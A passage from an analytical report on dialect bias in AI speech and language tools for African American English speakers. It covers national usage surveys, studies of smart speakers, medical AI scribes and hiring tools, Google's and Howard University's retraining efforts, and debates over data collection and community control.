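Liang and Wassink quote the Atlanta participant who felt "defeated" as saying "I feel I should be compensated", and take this to be about contributing to better software. In the questionnaire, those words are part of an answer to a different question, about paying for a product that recognizes more dialects. The full option was "Not willing to pay—I feel I should be compensated", and 41 percent of the Atlanta respondents chose it. Some of them may have wanted money for their recordings. Others may have objected to paying extra for a product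 that works for other people at the normal price, and had no other way to say no on the questionnaire.

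## Whether dialect failures reduce access to AI services

Dialect failures have not kept Black Americans as a group away from AI tools. In a February 2026 survey, Black adults were about as likely as white adults to use chatbots and to own a smart speaker, though one federal survey had a different result for adults. Black teenagers use chatbots more than white teenagers do. But the tools may not work equally well for people who use them at similar rates, and patients and job applicants may have no say in whether software processes their speech. Researchers have measured more errors from such software for Black patients in home nursing, but the studies cited here don't show whether anyone got worse care as a result.

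### From errors to lost services

The claim that these failures widen inequality has three steps: tools fail AAE speakers more often, AAE speakers therefore use them less or get less out of them, and they end up without services that other people gain. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tools fail AAE speakers more often | Strong for speech recognition; for chatbots, mainly one audit of a shopping assistant |
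| AAE speakers use the tools less | Most national figures show no such gap by race, and they don't cover dialect |
| AAE speakers get less out of the tools they use | Accuracy tests, and small studies of people who repeat or abandon requests |
| AAE speakers lose care, jobs or other services | Plausible, but none of the studies cited here followed people that far |

Using a tool less is different from getting less out of it. A survey can measure how many people use a tool, but finding out whether it worked for them requires checking what it did. The Atlanta survey, which covered only regular users of voice technology, doesn't show whether dialect failures lead people to use these tools less or get less out of them.

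### National surveys of use

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults about AI from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers about chatbots by race. Pew's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* draws on a survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Dataconomy reported Pew's overall figures for use. The Census Bureau asked adults in June 2025 whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives the results.

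| Question | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI chatbots (Pew) | 49% | 46% |
| Adults who use chatbots daily (Pew) | 24% | 20% |
| Employed adults who use chatbots for work (Pew) | 36% | 36% |
| Adults who get medical advice from chatbots (Pew) | 21% | 18% |
| Adults who have a smart speaker (Pew) | 35% | 33% |
| Teenagers who use chatbots (Pew) | 68% | 58% |
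| Teenagers who are very or extremely confident with chatbots (Pew) | 37% | 23% |
| Adults who report AI use in their household (Census Bureau) | 46.6% | 57.3% |

Pew's survey of adults shows no sign that Black Americans avoid these tools. It included only 505 Black adults, with a margin of error of 4.9 points, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance. The differences were larger for two uses, with Black adults more likely than white adults to turn to chatbots for news (18 percent against 10) and emotional support (15 percent against 7).

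The difference is clearer among teenagers. About six in ten Black teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork, compared with roughly half of white teenagers. About four in ten Black teenagers said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, a larger share than among white teenagers. These answers make it seem unlikely that dialect failures are driving young Black people away from chatbots.

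The evidence on voice assistants is weaker. Pew asked whether people had a smart speaker but didn't ask how often they used it, so its count includes speakers that nobody uses. The question also leaves out Siri and other assistants on phones.

The Census Bureau's figures show the opposite, with reported AI use almost 11 percentage points lower among Black respondents than white respondents. Differences in income and education may explain some of that gap. In the same survey, reported use rose from 40.2 percent in households earning under $25,000 to 76.7 percent in those earning $150,000 or more. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a regression analysis of 7,209 adults in that survey, also found that AI use rises strongly with education and income.

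Income doesn't explain why the two surveys' results differ. Pew found a similar pattern by income, with chatbot use at 41 percent among lower-income adults and 66 percent among upper-income adults, but no comparable gap between Black and white adults. The difference in the surveys' questions may explain more. The Census Bureau asked about every kind of AI tool and everyone in the household, so the answer depends on who else lives there and how much the respondent knows about their use of AI. Pew's survey is the better guide to individual use because it asked people about themselves and is eight months more recent, but it doesn't settle the matter.

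### How equal use can hide worse service

A group with more users can still get fewer useful answers. Suppose 49 of every 100 people in Group A and 46 of every 100 in Group B use a chatbot, and each user makes ten requests a week. If the chatbot handled 80 percent of Group A's requests properly and 90 percent of Group B's (these rates are invented), Group A would get 392 useful answers a week per 100 people and Group B would get 414.

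useful answers = users × requests per user × success rate

Group A: 49 × 10 × 0.8 = 392

Group B: 46 × 10 × 0.9 = 414

A survey would report that Group A used the chatbot more, and it would be right.

Some people keep using tools that often fail them. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) quotes a participant who talked to an Amazon Echo Dot "a lot, like when I'm cooking", although it often replied that it hadn't understood. Someone reading a survey of usage could mistake this participant's frequent use for satisfaction.

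Some people may also rely on a flawed tool because they have nothing better. In Pew's survey of teenagers, one in five from households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7 percent from households earning $75,000 or more. Families that can pay a tutor have less need of a chatbot, so heavier use by poorer teenagers might reflect a shortage of other help as much as good service from chatbots.

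Averages by race can also hide differences among Black users. Those who mostly speak mainstream English might use chatbots more than white Americans do, while those who use the most AAE use them less, and these differences could cancel out in the average. Averages could hide lost use, too, because Black Americans may be keener on these tools than white Americans, as the teenagers' answers suggest, and might use them even more if the tools worked equally well for everyone.

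A less worrying explanation is that many Black users rarely type AAE to a chatbot and so rarely run into its failures. This probably applies to a lot of schoolwork and office work. It applies less well to emotional support, where people are more likely to write as they talk. Among Black teenagers, 21 percent had sought emotional support from a chatbot, compared with about one in ten white teenagers.

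### Asking a smart speaker about health

Between March 2020 and January 2021, Harrington and colleagues studied 30 Black adults aged 50 or over from lower-income neighborhoods in Chicago and Detroit, focusing mainly on health information. Eleven had no computer, so they couldn't type their question on one when a voice assistant failed.

Participants first spent five days writing down health questions they would ask a website or voice assistant. In interviews, they then explained which source they would choose for various problems. Finally, each tried a Google Home smart speaker, making 12 or 13 requests on average. The most common health topics were life with a chronic illness and the doses and interactions of medicines.

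All but two participants had trouble waking the speaker, often because they left out the "Hey" in "Hey Google" or said "Hi" instead. The speaker also interrupted people. When a participant who was borderline diabetic asked for information on preventing diabetes, it began answering halfway through the question and gave general facts about glucose intolerance. Another participant asked "how do I find if I'm diabetic" and heard about early signs and symptoms only after changing the question to "what do I do if I'm diabetic".

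Participants often dropped a question and asked about something else. This is an observed loss of access, since they wanted health information and didn't get it from the device. Harrington and colleagues don't say how many questions ended this way or whether participants later found the answers elsewhere.

Many participants believed they had to use standard English with the smart speaker. One said users had to change their words and diction, with "no ebonic". Another wanted an answer right away and said having to work out how to ask was "defeating my purpose". Some had expected to change how they spoke before they tried the device, because they had been code-switching with people for decades.

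Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains the breakdowns better than age does. Their study can't separate the two, because no white or younger people took the same test. Seventeen of the participants had never used a smart speaker, and a beginner of any race can forget a wake phrase. Neither of the diabetes questions contains obvious AAE grammar. Some failures had more to do with content than with language. For example, participants asked which blood pressure or blood sugar readings were right for a Black woman of their age, and the speaker often replied that it didn't understand.

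The researchers only "suspect" that such experiences may lead people to stop using voice assistants for health information. They didn't follow participants over time or measure their health. Assistants built on large language models probably handle loosely worded questions better than a Google Home did in 2020, so some of these failures may now be rarer.

Dialect failures would do more harm if health services began to rely on voice assistants. *Black Older Adults’ Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (2025) describes a shortage of staff to help frail older people at home with exercise and nutrition, and proposes that smart speakers with language models could do some of this work. A patient whom the assistant misunderstood could plausibly lose part of their treatment, but this has not been measured.

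### Medical notes written by software

Patients can stop using a smart speaker more easily than they can avoid software that listens during a doctor's visit. An AI scribe records the conversation, turns it into text and uses a language model to write the medical note. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang estimate in *Beyond human ears* (2025) that about 30 percent of physician practices use one. In one large health system, more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months.

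Patients rarely see the transcript, so they can't repeat or rephrase what the software got wrong. If a patient says "my chest be hurting", meaning that it hurts regularly, and the software writes "my chest is hurting", a doctor who reads the note later could mistake a recurring symptom for a new one.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in *Decoding disparities* (2024). They recorded nurses' visits to 16 Black and 19 white patients of a home care service in New York City. They chose the ten longest recordings with little background noise, five from each group, and had people with healthcare experience transcribe them. They compared these transcripts with the output of speech recognition software. The table shows median word error rates for the patients' speech.

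| Software | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general transcription service | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon's medical transcription service | 54% | 37% |
| OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 | 75% | 72% |

The gap for Whisper could easily be due to chance. The gaps for Amazon's services are about as large as those in the 2020 comparison of five companies, but they come from ten people, so one patient with a weak voice could shift a group's result a lot. Zolnoori and colleagues compared patients by race and didn't measure how much AAE anyone used.

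Some of the errors came from assigning correctly recognized words to the wrong speaker. This was the main reason Amazon's general service had an average error rate of 86 percent on utterances of fewer than five words. These errors probably don't explain the racial gap, since utterances averaged about 13 words in both groups.

The software did worse for Black patients on some kinds of words, but both Amazon services had higher error rates for white patients on names of medicines and other medical terms. These terms are among the most important words in a medical note, but the sample contained only 21 of them, too few to show an advantage for Black patients. The largest distortions in the Black patients' transcripts were in words about emotion, which would matter if a clinic used the transcripts to look for signs of depression.

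An error in the transcript may not reach the finished note, because the language model can correct it from context. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Whisper made more errors on clinical texts for non-native English speakers, and GPT-4o then recovered the lost accuracy. Errors in AAE might be harder to correct. A model can use medical context to work out which drug a patient meant, but it is more likely to change "be hurting" to "is hurting" than to change "is hurting" to "be hurting".

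*Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* describes a 2025 simulation in Bristol, England, that checked the scribes' finished summaries for omissions, factual errors and invented content. The simulation covered international English accents and speech impairments. A similar test with AAE speakers would be much more informative than another comparison of word error rates.

Topaz and colleagues warn that patients with "non-standard accents" may get inadequate notes. Their evidence on Black patients comes from earlier research, including the New York study, which Topaz also worked on, so the warning adds no new data. They do show that transcription errors can injure people, though their example didn't involve dialect. Older dictation software once changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

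It is also unclear whether software makes matters worse. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI scribes published in October 2026, points out that notes written by hand are more likely to describe minority patients in stigmatizing terms. An AI scribe could reduce that problem while adding errors of its own. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare both kinds of notes for the same patients and see what treatment followed, which none of the studies cited here does.

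### Automated job interviews

Some employers also use AI to transcribe applicants' interview answers and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection* that the scoring models work from the transcript, so an applicant could lose credit for a good answer that the speech recognizer transcribed incorrectly.

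Ezema and colleagues found a similar problem in tutoring, where Black tutors lost their lead in the ratings when these were based on automatic transcripts. An employer choosing tutors by those ratings would have underrated the Black candidates. But the study didn't examine hiring, and nobody lost a job because of the scores.

Transcripts can also influence human judges. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content. A recruiter who watches a recorded interview with faulty captions might also rate the applicant lower, even though the applicant's voice is on the recording.

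The evidence on automated interviews is indirect for AAE speakers. A University of Washington study from November 2026 tested five national accents but not AAE, so it can't show how applicants who speak it would do.

Kondapally and colleagues suggest that a model that ranks résumés could place applicants lower for using AAE, leaving them with fewer interviews. But their test used tweets, and few people write a résumé the way they tweet. Applicants who polish their résumés with ChatGPT will also have removed most traces of AAE. The risk seems greater for short written answers and chat-based screening, where people write quickly.

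Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports on an analysis of 4 million job applications screened by an AI tool. For many job postings, the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates. Recommendation rates are a much more direct measure of lost job opportunities than word error rates are. But the analysis compared candidates by race rather than by dialect, and since Asian candidates also did worse, AAE can't be the whole explanation.

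Human recruiters may also judge applicants by how they sound. Automated interviews could leave speakers of African American English worse off than interviews with human recruiters do, or they could be unfair and still be an improvement. To find out, researchers would need to give the same interviews to software and to human recruiters and compare which applicants each would pass.

### Customer service and phone lines

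The clearest measured failure in customer service comes from Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Harvey and colleagues found that it got most product questions wrong when the questions left out "is" or "are". A shopper loses little by not learning whether a jacket is machine washable. The same weakness in an insurer's chatbot could leave someone without an answer about their cover, but the audit tested only shopping questions.

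Automated phone lines could do more harm because the caller may have no other way to reach the company. None of the studies cited here tested one with AAE speakers, and error rates from recorded interviews are a poor substitute. Recognizing a few menu words, such as "billing" or "repairs", is far easier than transcribing a conversation. The gaps found in speech recognition are more likely to matter on lines that ask callers to describe their problem, since that task is closer to dictation.

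How much a caller loses also depends on what the company does after an error. If the system passes the call to a person after one failed attempt, an AAE speaker might lose half a minute. If it hangs up after three, small differences in accuracy become important, because the chance of three failures in a row rises proportionally much faster than the chance of one. A company could use its own records to count the calls it loses this way, and could compare groups if it knew which callers spoke AAE.

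## What reduces the harm

Retraining speech recognizers on recordings of AAE has the best evidence of any remedy, though the gains are modest. In a 2023 experiment at Google, retraining cut the error rate on AAE voice searches from 6.5 to 6.0 percent without making recognition of mainstream English worse. Howard University and Google have since collected 600 hours of AAE speech, but Howard's announcement includes no error rates. Design changes could help with failures that more data can't fix, such as unwanted corrections, but researchers have tested few such changes.

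### Elevate Black Voices

Companies that run voice assistants have plenty of recordings, but few contain natural AAE. Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that this is mainly because Black users have learned to change how they speak to these products, so their requests contain less AAE than their conversations do. Google's privacy rules also limit what its researchers can take from users' requests.

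Heldreth, a research lead at Google, announced Project Elevate Black Voices, which set out to record African American English from people who weren't adjusting their speech for a machine. Google provided the money and the recording system. Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, recruited the speakers and managed the transcription.

The team held eight events around the country where Black panelists discussed technology and Black culture with local people, then invited the audience to contribute recordings of their speech. According to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence’s Bias*, volunteers answered ten audio questions a day for three weeks. Many questions were informal, to encourage natural speech. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that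 more than 530 African Americans in 32 states took part and were paid up to $599 each, and that a Black-owned company transcribed the recordings.

The result is nearly four times the size of CORAAL, the collection used in most studies of AAE recognition (about 159.5 hours from 222 main speakers, according to Mojarad and Tang). It may also contain more relaxed speech than CORAAL's interviews, because people sometimes use fewer AAE features when the interviewer is a stranger or isn't Black. To avoid this, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used only CORAAL interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, which left just 48 of more than 220.

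Howard University owns the recordings and decides who may use them. Google has a license to use them commercially. Researchers at historically Black colleges and universities can apply for access, and Howard says it will consider other applicants later.

The dataset came out in June 2025. In October 2026, *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (Hill, 2026) still described improving Google's speech recognition as work in progress. A separate Howard project has retrained speech recognizers on more than 200 hours of people answering questions in AAE. *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE* (Akomoize, Aryal and Washington, 2026) reports that errors are falling but gives no figures yet.

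### Retraining a recognizer

To retrain a recognizer, developers play it a recording, compare its transcript with a correct one, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make the correct transcript more likely. They repeat this over many recordings. They need much less data if they start from a recognizer that already works. In *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation* (2020), a network trained only on CORAAL got 60 percent of the words in its AAE test wrong, compared with 25 percent when the same network was first trained on five other collections of speech.

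Retraining a recognizer on AAE alone can make it worse at recognizing other speech. In the same study, researchers trained a smaller network on recordings of people reading The Wall Street Journal and then retrained it on CORAAL. It then got 38 percent of the words wrong on one set of Journal recordings, compared with 12 percent when the researchers mixed Journal recordings into the retraining. Mixing them in raised the error rate on AAE only slightly, from 41 percent to 43 percent.

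Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google (2023) wanted to improve a recognizer for short voice searches, but their labelled AAE recordings were long interviews and YouTube videos. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, they used about 43 hours of those recordings to train a classifier to tell AAE from other English. They ran it on a huge store of anonymized voice searches, using rough location as a second clue, and picked out about 8.4 million that were probably in AAE. A larger recognizer transcribed these searches, and the researchers retrained the smaller voice-search recognizer on the results. The retraining worked best with smaller adjustments at each step.

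They measured the gap between the varieties in relative terms:

relative gap = (AAE error rate − mainstream error rate) / mainstream error rate

The table shows three tests. The phrase test used the same two- or three-word sequences for both groups. The phrase test in the 2020 comparison also used identical wording.

| Test | AAE error rate, before and after | Mainstream error rate, before and after | Relative gap, before and after |
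|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, with AAE searches from the South | 6.5%, 6.0% | 5.2%, 5.2% | 25%, 15% |
| Searches from the 70 largest metropolitan areas | 6.6%, 6.4% | 4.3%, 4.4% | 54%, 45% |
| Identical short phrases | 2.1%, 1.8% | 1.2%, 1.3% | 75%, 38% |

Google's paper reports a 38.5 percent reduction in disparity. That figure is correct for the main test, but for an AAE speaker it means one fewer wrong word in every 200. The relative gap can also shrink because the recognizer gets worse for everyone else, which accounts for a good part of the improvement in the metropolitan test. When Garg and colleagues retrained only on the Southern searches, the gap in the main test fell furthest, to 11 percent, but both groups had more errors than after retraining on all the selected searches.

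Another weakness is that the same classifier chose the test searches, and it may have picked the AAE that was easiest to recognize. It found 95 percent of the AAE searches in one checked sample of 100 searches, but only 37 percent in another of 200. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they need test recordings chosen some other way.

Their method probably helps more with pronunciation than with grammar. The retrained recognizer wrote "car" where the old one had written "cough", and "Ronettes" where it had written "romance". But if the larger recognizer turned "I be in my office" into "I'll be in my office", the smaller one would have learned the same mistake. Training on correct human transcripts is the obvious way to avoid this, and Elevate Black Voices has 600 hours of transcribed speech. Such transcripts matter even for models already trained on a great deal of speech. The models that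 Chang and colleagues tested had learned to transcribe from 100 hours of audiobooks, in which AAE grammar is rare.

The Howard recordings have the same mismatch that Google's classifier was meant to solve, because talking about hobbies for 19 seconds isn't much like asking a voice assistant for a song. The recordings should help most with dictation, captions and medical notes, where people speak at length.

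### Understanding AAE without imitating it

A tool can interpret African American English (AAE) and still answer in mainstream English. Amazon's shopping assistant, for example, could do this if it were trained to recognize questions without "is" or "are". Answering in mainstream English would avoid the caricatures of AAE that users found insulting, but the tool would then use no other variety, which some Black users regret.

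The approach doesn't work for tools that write in the user's name, which have to write AAE as well as understand it. Someone who dictates "she be working late" in a message to a friend wants those words on the screen. Captioning tools and software that finishes a user's sentences also have to write AAE. Steering a model's internal numbers toward AAE might help with sentence completion, though it had limited effect in tests.

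Letting users choose which variety of English a tool speaks fits what many Black Americans said they wanted. But many people never open the settings menu, so most would still hear the default. If a company's records showed that a customer had chosen African American English, that would also be a strong clue to the customer's race, which is a reason to store the setting only on the phone.

Errors with names are easier to fix. A phone can add every name in the user's contacts to its word list, and can stop changing a word once the user has restored it. It will then miss some real mistakes. If "Tiana" is on the list, for example, the phone won't correct someone who types it but meant "Diana". Most people would surely accept that to have their own name left alone. A grammar checker could skip private messages unless the user asks it to check them, and could label habitual "be" in a cover letter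 as informal instead of wrong.

All of this is inferred from known complaints. An experiment that gave AAE speakers two versions of a keyboard for a month could show whether they made fewer corrections with one than with the other. When errors remain, an assistant can at least ask the user to repeat only the word it missed, not the whole request.

### Chatbots built for Black users

Several developers have built chatbots for Black users. Onyx Impact, which works against disinformation aimed at Black communities, launched one called Aisha in 2026. In *Aisha*, Diallo (2026) describes it as accurate and trained on Black sources. The developers of Latimer, an earlier chatbot named after the Black inventor Lewis Latimer, promise better answers about Black history and culture.

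A chatbot could know a great deal about Black history and still misread "they been left". Books and newspapers by Black writers are mostly in mainstream English, so adding them to a model's training data may teach it little about AAE. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model and given Black sources to search will probably still have that model's trouble with dialect.

The best comparison so far is between ChatGPT and ChatBlackGPT, which Black technologists released in June 2024. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (Egede, Al Haque and colleagues, 2025) put 271 questions about Black and African diaspora culture to both. Both answered in a neutral or positive tone. ChatBlackGPT's answers mostly needed a college reading level, while ChatGPT's were at about the level of grades 8 to 10, so some people could find ChatBlackGPT harder to use. The researchers read the answers to only four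 questions closely and didn't vary the dialect of the questions.

None of the studies cited here tests Aisha, Latimer or ChatBlackGPT on AAE. In a simple test, AAE speakers could write a few hundred questions as they would text them to a friend, then rewrite them in mainstream English. Researchers could then count how many questions each chatbot answers correctly in each version.

### Testing by dialect before release

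Few developers report how accurate their speech recognizers are for different accents, so a company can release one that works poorly for AAE speakers without customers knowing. A useful test would report the error rates for both AAE and mainstream American English, since the relative gap can shrink just because errors on mainstream speech increase. It would use equally good recordings for both groups, include plenty of AAE grammar, and report results by region.

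Developers can train on public test recordings, and a recognizer trained on CORAAL may do well on it but badly on new speakers. To avoid this, *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of speech in Kenyan languages, keeps 5 percent of its data as a hidden test, with no speaker appearing in both the training and test portions. Howard could do the same and score any company's recognizer without handing over the recordings, though Google would need to leave the hidden portion out of its own training.

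The University of Florida has another possible source, an archive of more than 600 oral history interviews. Moeller, Davis and colleagues (2024) suggest that a corpus made from it could help hold companies such as Amazon and Apple to account. Simmons, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) describe preparing interviews with African Americans from the Gulf South as training data. The same interviews can't safely be used both to train systems and to hold companies to account.

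### What companies disclose

Companies on US stock markets must disclose their material risks to investors, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether these disclosures warn of the harm that AI does to other people. They gathered 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to label the type of risk in each. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

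In half of those cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

The share of incidents without a warning depends on how strictly one matches incidents to warnings. Even if a warning about any AI harm counted, 26 percent of incidents would have had none. The public may also learn little from a match, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. A firm could count as having disclosed the risk by warning that its AI "may be biased", without ever publishing an error rate for Black speakers.

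Companies are unlikely to warn investors about poor recognition of AAE, because a customer who repeats a request three times costs them almost nothing. Incident databases rely on news reports, which rarely cover such small failures. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that public authorities could change this by holding companies accountable, since a likely fine or lawsuit would make the harm matter to investors.

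Some evidence suggests that publicity reduces harm. The same paper cites research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. It also cites a case in which AI companies narrowed gaps in error rates after outsiders published them. The second example is more useful for speech recognition. A table of error rates by dialect would help customers and journalists more than another paragraph about risk in an annual report.

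### Objections to collecting more speech

Better speech recognition requires recordings of Black Americans, who have reason to ask what they get in return. Lucretia Williams, who led the Howard project, told Flannery in *AI and HU* that her team held public events partly so that people wouldn't say "you're just taking our data". The project paid its volunteers and later sent them newsletters about the results.

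The Howard volunteers were treated better than most people whose speech becomes training data. The users whose voice searches Google selected in 2023 did the same kind of work without pay. Someone who told a historian their life story may not have expected it to train software either. But the Howard volunteers were paid only once, while Google can keep using their speech. According to Howard's announcement, Google may use the data to improve its own products, which could include synthetic Black voices as well as speech recognition. Volunteers who wanted Siri or Google to understand them might object to their speech being used to create synthetic voices.

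Better recognition also makes it easier to listen in on people. Software that transcribes AAE well could search recorded prison calls or flag conversations for the police at little cost. A classifier that finds AAE among millions of voice searches could also identify Black speakers for other purposes. But accuracy can also protect people from the police, because a bad transcript can make an innocent remark look like a threat. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* that misrecognition in policing and surveillance can endanger people.

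Contracts offer partial protection. *AfriVoices-KE* forbids using its recordings for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation, but its license ordinarily allows any use with credit, so the ban may be hard to enforce. Howard has its own fair-use guidelines and controls access more tightly. Once a company has trained a recognizer, rules about the recordings may not apply to customers who buy the service. Limiting what police and prisons may do with transcripts would require a law or a condition of sale.

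A large dataset can also make AAE look more uniform than it is. Elevate Black Voices covers 32 states but has only about 530 speakers, an average of fewer than 17 per state. Google trained its classifier on CORAAL interviews from only three communities. A recognizer could improve for speakers in Atlanta and stay inaccurate for those in rural North Carolina, even if its average accuracy looked acceptable. Slang and pronunciation also change, so developers would have to keep collecting data. Howard hopes to add other dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States.

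### Community control

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on fairer speech and language technology and concluded that technical fixes are necessary but not enough. They want the speakers affected to share decisions at every stage, including what the product is for, who owns the recordings, what counts as success, and what happens after release. After release, they propose giving community boards or data trusts real authority over updates, retraining and withdrawal.

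AAE speakers know which errors insult them or change their meaning, and word error rate doesn't measure either. A trusted organization should also get better recordings, because people are more likely to speak naturally to someone they trust. A board that can stop a release is harder for a company to ignore than feedback it requests from the community. The review found that researchers seldom go this far, and none of the machine learning papers it covered used an audit led by the community.

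The proposal is untested. Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure whether community control lowers error rates, and they left out reports that communities wrote themselves, which might contain some of the evidence. They also don't settle who would speak for tens of millions of people who disagree about whether a machine should use AAE at all. A board of academics might rule out things that other Black users would enjoy.

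Elevate Black Voices has been cited as a model, and it puts ownership in the hands of a Black institution, Howard University. But nothing in Howard's announcement gives a vote to the 530 people who made the recordings. Apple and Amazon can't use the recordings, so for now their Black customers gain nothing from them, while Google gets an advantage over its competitors. Howard could eventually license the data more widely and require each company to publish its error rates for African American English in return.
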